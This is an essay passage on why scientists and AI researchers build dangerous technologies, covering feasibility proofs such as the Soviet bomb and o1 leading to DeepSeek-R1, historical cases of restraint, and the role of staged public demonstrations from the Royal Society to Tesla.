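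Other surveys suggest that the mix of motives varies with the workplace. *Fire in the Belly?* (Sauermann, 2017), a study of more than 10,000 American research employees, found that those in startups cared less about salary and job security, and more about independence and responsibility, than those in established firms. In *Not in the Job Description*, a study of more than 2,000 academics, Cohen, Sauermann and Stephan criticize earlier work for concentrating on recognition, challenge and money and ignoring the wish to have an impact on others. That wish may lead a person to build a powerful technology or to refuse to build it.

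### What AI researchers say about themselves

The best-known admission of this motive by an AI researcher is from Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades developing deep learning, the training of many-layered networks that underlies modern AI. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a conversation between the two men at a Royal Society meeting in London. Hinton said that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

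The remark deserves some weight because it is unflattering and because Hinton had a more respectable answer ready but didn't use it. But it was also a quick reply to an awkward question in a crowd, and its wording echoes Oppenheimer, so Hinton may have been reaching for a familiar line. He had just said that he expected no human-level AI before 2070. With the consequences that far off, a researcher can pursue discovery now and leave them for later with little apparent harm. Hinton also worked for Google, which had bought his company, so he did not have to choose here between enjoyment and money.

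Ten years later, Hinton gave a different explanation in an interview with Rogelberg (2025), *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*. He said that researchers work on problems that arouse their curiosity and do not start with the question of humanity's future. They have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or generate convincing videos. By then he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity after superintelligence arrived.

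Hinton's two statements describe different states of mind. In 2015 he was aware of a harm and said that the attraction of discovery outweighed it. The researchers he described in 2025 do not weigh the harm at all, because a problem of manageable size occupies their attention. The second account resembles Feynman's and the one Wilson gave in 1970. It applies to any task interesting enough to fill the day, even one that is not especially sweet. But Hinton was generalising about other people and did not say how he knew.

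In the same interview he said that short-term profits drive the research for the owners of the companies. If he is right about both groups, the owners may decide which little goals are available, while curiosity makes employees good at pursuing them. Bostrom gives a similar explanation in Khatchadourian's article, saying that a one percent improvement in Amazon's book recommendation program is worth a lot of money, which encourages people to look for the next improvement. By 2015 large technology companies were in what Khatchadourian calls an arms race, buying AI firms and hiring new PhDs so fast that people worried about a shortage of talent in universities. Profit can drive this research even if nobody finds the work beautiful, but it explains why there are so many jobs in AI better than it explains why a particular person accepts one, or what she works on there when she has a choice.

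Pay is the obvious reason to accept such work. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen recalls meeting a senior employee of a well-known AI startup who put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 50 percent. When Nielsen asked why this person worked there, the answer was that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen says that he often meets people who fear serious damage from AI and work on it anyway, and that their justifications sometimes seem carefully thought out but too often seem self-serving or self-deceiving. His example is one anonymous conversation at a party, and the person may have been joking. It is still a useful counterweight to Hinton, because this speaker also admitted to an unflattering motive, but the motive was pay rather than curiosity.

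Some researchers say instead that a dangerous technology is safer in the hands of people who take the danger seriously. When Google bought the AI company DeepMind, DeepMind required that its work never serve espionage or defence and that an ethics board oversee the research. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at an Oxford institute that studies threats to humanity, told Khatchadourian that he was happy DeepMind was among the companies most likely to build general AI, because "They recognize there are some problems." On this view, joining a careful company is a duty, whether or not the work is enjoyable.

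Fear of a German bomb was an early version of this reasoning, so Los Alamos offers a rough check on it. When Germany dropped out of the race, one scientist left. This shows that people can join for one reason and stay for others, and that they may not reconsider when the original reason no longer holds. It does not prove that those who stayed had been insincere in 1943. The war with Japan was still on, and Wilson, at least, said that he and his colleagues learned only at the end of the war how little the Germans had achieved. AI companies have many rivals, so the disappearance of one is unlikely to test the argument in the same way. A researcher who relies on it could still say in advance what change in the other companies would make her stop.

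### Enjoying a problem and wanting to be first

Hinton's phrase "the prospect of discovery" covers two wishes that are easy to confuse. A scientist may want the enjoyment of working something out, which she can have even if somebody else has already done it, or she may want to be the first to discover it. In the sum, the wish for enjoyment belongs to E and the wish to be first mostly to R. Both give her a reason to keep working while she is ahead, but if a rival publishes first, only the enjoyment is still a reason.

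The physicist Freeman Dyson, in a 2011 article that Longreads excerpts, wrote that Feynman never showed any resentment when Dyson published some of his ideas before he did. Feynman said that he avoided disputes over priority by following a rule: "Always give the bastards more credit than they deserve." He apparently did not share Max Perutz's concern with being first; Perutz spent years afraid that someone else would solve haemoglobin before him. Dyson was writing about a friend, and a physicist with ideas to spare can more easily be generous, but the case still shows that a scientist can love the work without guarding the credit.

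At Los Alamos, too, scientists could want to know the answer without wanting to beat a rival to it. Germany's surrender ended the race that most of them thought they were in, but they would not know whether their calculations were right until the test. Secrecy kept them from publishing the answer, so they could not get ordinary scientific credit for it either. The curious colleagues whom Rotblat described wanted to see the result, although no rival was about to get it first. Duty, habit and concern for their careers may also have kept them there, but a wish to beat the Germans could not have.

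Deep learning before about 2010 is a similar case within AI. Khatchadourian writes that researchers struggled for decades to make the technique work well because their computers were too weak. Hinton kept at it through those years, when the approach promised less reward than it does now. Enjoyment would explain his persistence, but so would a stubborn belief that the method would eventually succeed. Hans Bethe credited the same quality with keeping Edward Teller working on the hydrogen bomb. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a researcher who likes an idea too much may also overestimate its chances.

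## Proof that something can be done

Hinton and Teller both spent years on ideas that many of their colleagues doubted. Once the ideas worked, other people no longer had to take them on faith. A researcher who had never cared for neural networks, or who had hoped that nobody would ever build a hydrogen bomb, now knew that the idea worked and had to decide what to do about it.

Results like these are feasibility proofs. Unlike a demonstration, a feasibility proof needs no audience, and unlike a product, it needs no users. The hydrogen device that the United States exploded in 1952 proved that fusion bombs were possible, though it was far too big for any aircraft to carry as a weapon. A demonstration can fall short of proof if the presenters have picked the one case in which their machine works. A newly released AI model is often a proof, a demonstration and a product at once, which makes it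 hard to tell which of them its developer's rivals are reacting to.

Feasibility comes in degrees. In an October 1945 talk quoted by Galison and Bernstein, Norris Bradbury called "feasible" a "weasel word" because people used it for everything from laboratory experiments to the possibility of building something. He thought that only building a thing settled whether it was feasible, and that someday somebody had to know the answer for the hydrogen bomb. If he was right, nobody can find out whether a weapon is possible before deciding whether to make one.

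### How a proof changes other people's choices

In the sum p × R + E − K, the chance of success p is the product of several chances. Suppose the researcher with two AI projects thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the capability project is possible with present methods, a 2/3 chance that she would choose the right method, and a 0.6 chance that she would then carry it out well enough. The product is 0.2, the figure she started with. When another laboratory succeeds, the 1/2 becomes 1 and p rises to 0.4. If she also learns which method the laboratory used, the 2/3 becomes 1 and p rises to 0.6.

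At 0.4, the capability project is worth 25 to her and the safety project 13, so she switches before she knows anything about the method. Keeping the method secret still slows a laboratory's rivals, but in this example announcing the result is enough to change their minds.

The effect depends on how much doubt there was beforehand. Had she been 95 percent sure that the project was possible, the announcement would have raised p only from 0.38 to 0.4. The discoverers may learn little from publishing, since they have watched the work succeed for months. Outsiders are the most likely to change their minds, especially managers and ministers who control money and cannot judge the technical arguments themselves.

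A proof also makes refusing look pointless. Suppose that five other laboratories are trying to build something harmful, and that each has an independent 20 percent chance of success. If a researcher refuses to help a sixth, there is a 33 percent chance that nobody builds it. If a proof raises each laboratory's chance to 60 percent, that figure falls to 1 percent. With only two other laboratories, it falls from 64 percent to 16 percent, so refusing remains more worthwhile when few people can do the work. But the calculation assumes that all the other laboratories are trying, and people who call a technology inevitable often assume this without checking.

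Some physicists understood the danger of revealing that something was possible. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which often criticised official secrecy, decided in the late 1940s not to print speculation about the hydrogen bomb, in case it encouraged the Soviet Union to start work on one.

### The Soviet bomb after Hiroshima

The Soviet Union had a small atomic project during the war, and its spies reported on the American one. But Holloway, in *Stalin and the bomb*, dates Stalin's crash programme to the period after Hiroshima, when the Americans had shown that the bomb could be built. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a committee under Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, with authority to take whatever people and materials it needed. The spies' reports had not led to such an effort. Beria had worried that they might be a Western trick to make the Soviet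 Union waste its money, but the destruction of Hiroshima ruled that out.

The American government then also revealed part of the method. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Groves released an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011), it covered the project's administration and the basic science behind it, and the government's own bookseller sold copies. Smyth left out how the Nagasaki bomb worked, but he described the main ways of producing uranium and plutonium for a bomb and reported that several had succeeded, so a reader could avoid paying for methods that failed. Soviet publishers soon published a Russian translation.

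The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the crash programme began. It is hard to say how much of that speed came from knowing that a bomb was possible. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had supplied a detailed design of the American bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed. Historians usually think this saved a year or two. Hiroshima raised R as well as p, because it showed Stalin what a country with the bomb could do to a country without one. Most Soviet physicists already believed a bomb was possible, so the person whose estimate changed most was probably Stalin, who decided how much to spend.

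The Soviet test then had a similar effect in the other direction. American physicists had repeatedly predicted a Soviet bomb about five years after Hiroshima, but planners at Los Alamos had assumed it would not come before 1952. John Manley, the associate director, concluded that the laboratory should stop assuming any timetable for the Soviet Union and go as fast as its resources allowed. Teller warned that if the Soviets demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first, "our situation will be hopeless". Nobody had yet shown that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but the Soviet success with an older weapon had raised American estimates of what Soviet scientists could do next.

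### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

A more recent case has a clearer timetable and involved no stolen blueprints. On 12 September 2024 the AI company OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known "reasoning model", a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, with one attempt at each. The company's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12 percent.

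OpenAI also disclosed its general method, large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward for success), and published charts in which accuracy rose steadily as the model trained for longer or spent longer on each answer. It did not publish the details of the training, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, giving "competitive advantage" as one of several reasons. Outsiders therefore knew that such a model could be built, and roughly how, but had to work out the rest.

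Many teams immediately tried to reproduce o1. One of them wrote in *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) that the model's announcement had "dramatically altered" AI research, although the team did not expect to match o1 with the little information available. By November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) compared seven attempts, two of them the team's own. The team's second attempt relied on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, in this case o1. By selling access to o1, OpenAI had also given rivals some of the material for copying it, a shortcut that a published theorem or an exploded bomb does not offer.

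In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that did about as well. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported 79.8 percent on the same competition, slightly above the December version of o1. They credited OpenAI with first getting these gains from longer reasoning, and wrote that how to do it remained "an open question" for other researchers.

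DeepSeek took an existing language model and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics questions with a single result. A program rewarded the model for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Nobody wrote example solutions for it to imitate. Over thousands of training steps, the model's answers grew longer, it began to go back and correct its mistakes, and its score on the competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. This version wrote badly and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added some human-checked examples and further training to produce the final model.

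DeepSeek might have reached the same result without o1. Its staff had published the reinforcement learning algorithm used for R1 earlier in 2024, before o1 appeared that September. Guo and colleagues also acknowledged that the web pages used to train their base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although they said they had not included these on purpose. The most plausible effect of o1 was to give DeepSeek a reason to put its effort into this line of work rather than the alternatives, several of which other researchers were still pursuing. That would have brought R1 forward, though nobody can say by how many months.

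DeepSeek's release was a second proof of feasibility, and this time the method was published too. When the work appeared in the journal *Nature*, CGTN (2025) reported that the training that turned the base model into R1 cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve the algorithms (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*). *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that another reviewer, Lewis Tunstall, said researchers were already applying the methods to other models and to subjects beyond mathematics and coding.

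Four months was not unusually fast. The research organisation Epoch AI uses an index of many tests to compare the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the open models were about three months behind on average in October 2025 and four months behind in the first part of 2026. In tests of hacking ability in October 2026, the gap was six to seven months. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

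These gaps may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which makes their models look closer to the leaders than they are. The figures also do not separate the effect of a proof from the effects of distillation, published research or staff who change employers. Still, even ten months is a short lead, and the followers' models can be harder to control. Guo and colleagues warned that anyone who downloads R1 can train it further and weaken its safety protections. A laboratory deciding whether to reveal a new ability should therefore consider both whether its own version is safe and what will happen when others have the ability too.

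### From "it can be built" to "we should build it"

In 2019 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a New York Times reporter that "Technology happens because it is possible" (Metz, 2023, *The ChatGPT King Isn’t Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*). Altman was deliberately paraphrasing Oppenheimer, according to Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*. The closest thing Oppenheimer is known to have said is that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them". Oppenheimer was talking about discoveries. Altman's version is a much larger claim, because a technology, unlike a law of nature, exists only if people pay for it and build it.

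As an argument for building something, the claim runs like this:

1. The technology can be built.
2. If it can be built, somebody will build it.
3. So it will exist whether or not we build it.
4. If it will exist anyway, it is better that we build it first.
5. So we should build it.

A feasibility proof shows only that something can be built, which is the first step of the argument. People who call the whole argument a technological imperative, the claim that whatever can be built will or should be built, combine a prediction with advice. Galison and Bernstein found three versions of the imperative in the hydrogen bomb debate, and each supports a different part of the argument.

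Teller gave the abstract version, that science by its nature follows every line of inquiry and that trying to stop the pursuit of knowledge was futile and immoral. This supports step 2, but mainly by assertion. Scientists leave most possible projects undone because nobody wants the result enough to pay for it, and a hydrogen bomb needed far more than curiosity. Teller's own account of 1947 to 1949, when almost nobody worked on the weapon, is evidence against him.

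In the political version, scientists had a duty to the public to find out what was possible, and the elected government would decide what to do with it. Bradbury compared this to studying cancer, which people do without wanting anyone to catch it. He added that thorough testing would do more than any manifesto to convince people that nuclear energy was safe only in a cooperating world. This version doesn't depend on step 2, since the duty would hold even if no other country was interested. It does depend on a government making the decision, as Truman did in January 1950. When a company both develops an AI system and decides whether to sell it, the argument loses the division of labour that made it respectable.

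AI companies' defenders most often use the competitive version of this argument. In the case of the bomb, the reasoning was that if it was feasible, either the United States or the Soviet Union would build it, so American scientists had to make sure their country was first. This depends on what the rival would do, and the physicists disagreed about that. Oppenheimer told Luis Alvarez over lunch in October 1949 that the Soviets would build the weapon only if the Americans did. He was probably wrong, since Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

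But even if step 2 is true, the rest does not follow easily. Step 3 leaves out when the technology will arrive. Teller himself wrote that opponents could delay the bomb by some years, and a few years can matter a lot if people use them to agree on rules or learn how to make a technology safe. Step 4 assumes that being first keeps the technology out of worse hands, but the first laboratory to succeed also shows its rivals that it can be done. If o1 made R1 arrive sooner, OpenAI shortened its own lead by releasing it. A company that expects a rival to succeed within weeks anyway has less to lose by going first, so the argument is stronger the closer the race is.

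The argument that others will build it anyway can also be self-fulfilling. If each of five laboratories builds only because it expects the other four to, all five may build what none would have built alone. Einstein and the physicist Victor Weisskopf objected to this passivity in 1950. Einstein said that weapons of mass destruction depended on the work of scientists and engineers, who therefore carried a particularly heavy responsibility. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the same lesson for AI, arguing that the Manhattan Project's scientists had considerable influence. The record of such influence is mixed, since the physicists who stayed away from the hydrogen bomb may have delayed it by anywhere from almost nothing to four years.

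### Technologies that people held back

In several cases, people have left a dangerous technology alone after it looked feasible, so step 2 is not a law.

By 1969 the United States had been developing biological weapons for a quarter of a century. It had produced the germs in quantity and tested how far aircraft could spread them. That November, President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons and ordered the stocks destroyed. His advisers thought them unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued for stopping because the weapons would be cheap, so by developing them the United States would only be showing poorer countries how to kill on a large scale.

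The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Step 2 was true, but step 5 still did not follow, because the United States did not need such weapons to deter an enemy that had them. The case also shows the harm of poor detection. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had been convinced the Americans were cheating too.

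In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg, one of the pioneers, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists complied, as far as anyone knows. The following February, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The voluntary seven-month pause gave time to write rules, and a large industry grew up under them, so Asilomar doesn't show that scientists can give up a powerful technology.

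There is still no confirmed case of a cloned human child. Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, so law is only part of the explanation. Cloning also fails often and can produce sick animals, most people find the idea of cloning a person repellent, and few would pay for it when infertile couples have other options. In a related case, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court sent him to prison, and no rush of imitators followed. His announcement did little to raise anyone's estimate of success, which was already fairly high, and his punishment made imitation look riskier.

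The most recent appeal against a line of research came before anyone had shown that it could succeed. Many of the molecules of life have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and organisms use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, wrote in the journal Science that nobody should try to create a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought one was at least a decade away, so nobody yet had a product, career or investment that depended on it.

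| | Shown to work when restraint began? | Commercial value given up | How easily others could detect a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Almost none | Hard | US stopped, Soviet Union expanded in secret |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Large, but not yet obvious | Fairly easy, since scientists published | Seven-month pause, then rules |
| Human cloning | In animals | Small | Hard before a birth | No confirmed case |
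| Mirror bacteria | No | Small | Fairly easy while few laboratories have the skills | Too early to judge |
| Advanced AI | Yes, for many abilities | Very large | Easy for huge data centres, hard for small projects | |

Commercial value is the biggest difference between AI and the other technologies that people have restrained. When people gave up a technology altogether, they lost little money by it. In the one case where the technology was valuable, they settled for a short delay and conditions on its use. One case is not enough for a rule, but it suggests that a pause in AI research is easier to get than an agreement to give it up. OpenAI began selling an early version of o1 on the day it announced the model, so there was no gap between showing that it could be done and selling it.

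Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and restraint is more useful when there are few builders, as the example of two rivals against five suggests. But DeepSeek's bill shows how much cheaper it can be to follow them. An agreement among the leaders might delay the next proof for years. After that proof, the agreement would have to cover many more people, including those who only need to download a model and train it further.

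Detection also gets harder after the first success. Inspectors could find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, but the extra training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 was far smaller. It is also hard to define what AI researchers would be giving up. A cloned baby or a mirror bacterium is distinct enough to name in a law. The method behind o1 improved the model's mathematics, programming and, by OpenAI's own tests, resistance to users who try to get harmful answers, so banning it would also have meant giving up some safety.

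The scientists who wrote about mirror bacteria had another advantage, because they could describe the organism and its dangers ten years before anyone could make it. AI developers can predict that a larger model will score better, but they often learn which particular abilities it has only after training it. By then the proof that those abilities are feasible exists, at least inside the company, and it is too late to argue about whether to obtain it.

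## What a public demonstration does

To attract money, staff or customers with a result, a laboratory has to show it to outsiders. Most of them will watch for a few minutes and be unable to check what they saw.

A demonstration can look exactly like an experiment and use the same equipment, but an experimenter does not know how the experiment will come out. A demonstrator has already made the thing work, often many times, and repeats it for an audience that has not seen it. A failed experiment may mean that the theory behind it is wrong, whereas the audience usually blames the presenter for a failed demonstration.

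### Trying and showing at the Royal Society

English experimenters in the 1660s "tried" an experiment in private until it worked and then "showed" it in public. Robert Hooke, curator of experiments at the Royal Society in London, had to have something ready for its weekly meetings. He prepared in his own rooms, and his diary records many failures, including a whole day on a fire experiment he could not get to work. The fellows did not want to see failures, and when a show went wrong, they ordered him to try it by himself at home.

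This attitude once led them to reject a real discovery. The chemist Robert Boyle believed that air pressure held up a column of water in a tube, so the water should fall when the tube stood in a glass vessel that his pump had emptied of air. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens reported that water carefully purged of air bubbles stayed up. Hooke got the same result in London, but the society's leaders had seen his pumps leak before and decided that this one had leaked too. They accepted the effect only after Boyle had seen it for himself and Huygens had come to London to produce it before witnesses. People who come to a demonstration to see one result are likely to blame the equipment if they see another.

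Still, the society expected its audience to judge what it saw. In *Seeing and Believing*, the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe how Boyle used witnesses to turn his results into accepted facts. He compared them to witnesses in a murder trial, where two could be enough to convict a man but one was not. For an important experiment with the pump, he named three mathematicians who had been present, among them Christopher Wren, and Hooke's rules called for witnesses to sign a register. An Oxford professor was considered a better witness than an Oxfordshire peasant because of his social standing.

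Most people would never see the pump, so Boyle also wrote long, detailed accounts, with engravings of the actual machine, to let readers picture the experiments as if they had been there. Shapin and Schaffer call this "virtual witnessing". Boyle thought these accounts should include failed experiments, partly to reassure beginners and partly to prove he was hiding nothing. Readers had to trust him, because very few people managed to repeat his work. Companies still invite witnesses to product demonstrations, but they seldom publish the failures.

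### Two crashes in 1984

In a 1988 paper, the sociologist Harry Collins used two crashes televised in 1984 to show what can happen when the public mistakes a demonstration for an experiment. Collins and Pinch (2002) retold the story for general readers in *Crash!*.

The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), which ran the power stations of England and Wales, sent used nuclear fuel to a reprocessing plant by rail, in steel containers called flasks. Many people thought this was dangerous. On 17 July 1984 the CEGB drove a 140-tonne locomotive with three carriages, at about 100 miles an hour, into a 48-tonne flask lying on a test track in Leicestershire.

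The CEGB's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), the information pack for the staged crash, promised guests viewing stands, box lunches and a running commentary. It also predicted which part of the train would hit which part of the flask, with timings in fractions of a second. The predictions came from computer calculations and from crashes with scale models, in which the flask had never leaked. The CEGB was staging the crash because politicians, trade unionists and local councillors worried that the public did not understand its case for the flasks' safety. It wrote that the event was not "essentially a scientific or engineering exercise".

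The flask survived, and Sir Walter Marshall, the CEGB's chairman, told the cameras that people who were not convinced by this were "not going to be convinced by anything".

The crash had proved less than he implied. By the CEGB's own calculations, the greatest force on the flask would be about half that in the standard safety test, a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding target. The front of a locomotive crumples, which reduces the force of the impact. The same type of flask had already passed the drop test in public in March. The flask was also of the newest design, forged in one piece, which was only then replacing the older ones. There was no fire, although international rules require a flask to withstand half an hour at 800°C. Greenpeace disputed how much the test had proved. None of this meant that the flasks were unsafe. An engineer would have found the drop test better evidence, but viewers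 who had watched the train crash into the flask probably thought that they had seen the harder test.

In the second crash, on 1 December 1984, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the space agency NASA brought down an empty Boeing 720 by remote control in the California desert. Passengers often survive the impact of a crash and then die when spilled fuel catches fire. The FAA hoped that an additive would stop jet fuel from turning into a mist that ignites easily. Preparations took more than four years, according to NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009). The plane hit the ground differently than planned and went up in a fireball. Quartz's *NASA made airliners safer by blowing one up in 1984* attributes the fireball to both the bad impact and the additive's limited effectiveness.

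Specialists learned much more than that from the crash test. The *Controlled Impact Demonstration Review* (1985) judged the impact survivable. All but one row of seats stayed in place, every emergency exit worked, and fire-blocking layers in the seats gave significant protection.

Supporters of the additive could say that this was not the crash they had prepared for, and opponents could answer that real crashes do not follow a plan either. For the specialists, the failed demonstration was once again an experiment with disputable results, while the public had seen a plane burn. The flask test depended on just as many choices, but because it succeeded, few viewers had reason to ask about them.

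### Inside a technology demo

*Demonstration Dynamics at a High-Tech Event* (Rosental, 2023) describes a one-day summit in Jerusalem in 2020, run by an investment company that the paper calls Promptinvest. More than 23,000 people registered, including 1,200 entrepreneurs and 470 venture capitalists. Promptinvest chose start-ups, invested in them and sold shares in its funds, so an impressive demonstration by a start-up also advertised Promptinvest.

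One session, advertised as "Demo Theater: No Pitches, just Wow", included a Wi-Fi box that also worked as a radar for tracking people at home. The demo took only about three minutes of a presentation that lasted nearly eleven. A young actor playing an 80-year-old called John sat down on a sofa, got up and fell over. A red dot on a screen followed him, and when he fell the system alerted his son and called an ambulance. The company's founder checked that John was all right and cancelled the ambulance.

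Rosental notes how little the demo included. The founder said that the radar could also count the people in a room and tell a human from an animal, but he showed neither. A buyer would want to know how often the system misses a fall and how often it calls an ambulance for someone who is only playing with the dog, and one actor falling on cue cannot show either.

In Rosental's view, demos persuade people and also give strangers something to talk about. The organisers had arranged more than 1,000 private meetings, and many other conversations began at booths, around a working device. Entrepreneurs were looking for investors, partners and customers, while investors used the demos to decide whom to back. People exchanged information and ideas during and after the showings, so presenters could also learn what visitors thought of a product.

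Demonstrations take time to prepare. *Stages of Technology* (Cornfeld, 2017) describes how engineers and marketers at the drone maker Parrot spend two to three months on the dance that their drones perform at an annual electronics show in Las Vegas. Cornfeld also found that investors at start-up contests reward polished presentation, although the contests are supposed to be about technology and finance.

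### What an audience cannot see

Preparing a demo takes time that the team could have spent improving the product, and an audience may not be able to tell which the team did. Suppose a system handles 80 percent of its users' tasks correctly, and another year of work would raise this to 99 percent. Someone who uses it 20 times a day would notice the improvement at once, because the chance of a day without an error would rise from about 1 percent to 82 percent. But an audience that watches it handle one task would see even the worse system succeed four times in five, and more often if the presenter picks the task. A success is only about 1.2 times as likely with the better system, so it is very weak evidence that the team did the extra year of work.

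A team whose funding depends on such audiences would do better to spend the year on a new ability. A good demo brings the team credit and may persuade a doubtful sponsor to pay for more of the same work. Finding out where the system breaks does neither, and it gives the team a reason to avoid those failures in the next demo.

### Blocks, pyramids and early AI

AI research around 1970 is a good place to look for these effects, because several of its leading figures later complained of them. The most admired program of the time was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It followed typed English instructions about a simulated table of coloured blocks and pyramids. If a user told it to pick up a block with something on top, it cleared the top first. SHRDLU could usually work out what "it" referred to in a sentence and could explain why it had moved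 something. Winograd published a long sample conversation, which became famous.

His MIT colleagues Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert defended small artificial worlds like this one as a sensible simplification, much as physicists begin with frictionless surfaces. Researchers would solve the small world and then enlarge it, but their attempts to enlarge it mostly failed. A program can hold every fact about a table of blocks, but nobody could list everything a reader needs to know to follow a children's story.

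In a 1991 interview for an oral history archive, Winograd said that he had worked through the famous conversation line by line. The program might or might not answer a question from outside it, and nobody had tried to make it good enough to hand to a stranger. "Pressure was for something you could demo," he said. He compared this to "demo or die", a phrase that Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023, in *Tech*) say was common at MIT's Media Lab in the 1980s. By his account, the need for a demo led him to leave this work undone, but he was speaking twenty years later, after he had turned against that whole approach to AI.

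The evidence is weaker for the idea that sponsors fund what they have seen. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI programs worked on toy problems but failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively. Donald Michie's group in Edinburgh had a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, and he defended the field against Lighthill in a televised debate. Support for AI still fell in most British universities, so an impressive demonstration evidently does not always persuade sponsors that the research is worth funding.

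John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, rejected Lighthill's conclusions but said that much AI work had the "Look, Ma, no hands" disease. He meant that researchers would program a computer to do something no computer had done before and write a paper announcing it, often without clearly explaining how the program worked, so other researchers learned very little from it.

Drew McDermott, then a young researcher at MIT, went further in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He mocked colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "understand", which made simple code sound intelligent. He also described a habit of building a rough first version, listing its faults and then writing as though the second version existed. He proposed a remedy close to Boyle's, saying that the field was "starving for a few carefully documented failures".

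McCarthy and McDermott knew the field from the inside, but neither gave counts to support his criticism, and public demonstrations were not the only cause of what they disliked. McCarthy was complaining about papers, and a scientist who wants credit for being first has a reason to write such papers even if she never faces an audience. Computers were also so weak that sometimes only a small world would fit. The critics' descriptions fit the example of the 80 percent system, because making an existing program reliable brought little credit compared with making a new one do something surprising. The problem persisted in the 1980s, when DARPA, the American military's research agency, required demonstrations in its big AI programme. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of that programme, has a passage headed "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

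### The demo that did not save its laboratory

On 9 December 1968 the engineer Douglas Engelbart showed a conference in San Francisco how people might one day work with computers, in a demonstration now called "the Mother of All Demos". He used a mouse, edited text on a screen, followed links between documents and talked to colleagues by video. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he was controlling a computer 30 miles away, at his laboratory in the Stanford Research Institute, and the audience gave him a standing ovation.

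Admiration for Engelbart's demo did not secure lasting funding for his laboratory. The laboratory grew for a few years afterwards, but the government agencies that paid for it had been doing so before the demo. They lost interest in the 1970s. Several of his best people, including Bill English, who had run the technical side of the demo, left for a new research centre that Xerox had opened nearby. The institute sold the system to a commercial computer company before the end of the decade.

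Engelbart's ideas did better than his laboratory. Xerox's researchers developed the mouse and the on-screen display much further, and Apple later sold both to the public. His larger aim, teams of highly trained people solving hard problems together through a shared system, attracted far fewer followers. The audience could see the devices more easily than this aim, but its enthusiasm may have had little to do with which ideas spread, because English and the others had built the system and took what they knew to Xerox. Engelbart's own system was also hard to learn, which would not have bothered anyone watching an expert use it.

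### A staged drive

Engelbart's system did what the audience saw it do. In October 2016 Tesla published a video of one of its cars driving through California streets and parking itself. The opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Tesla had just begun selling a "Full Self-Driving" option that it promised to deliver later.

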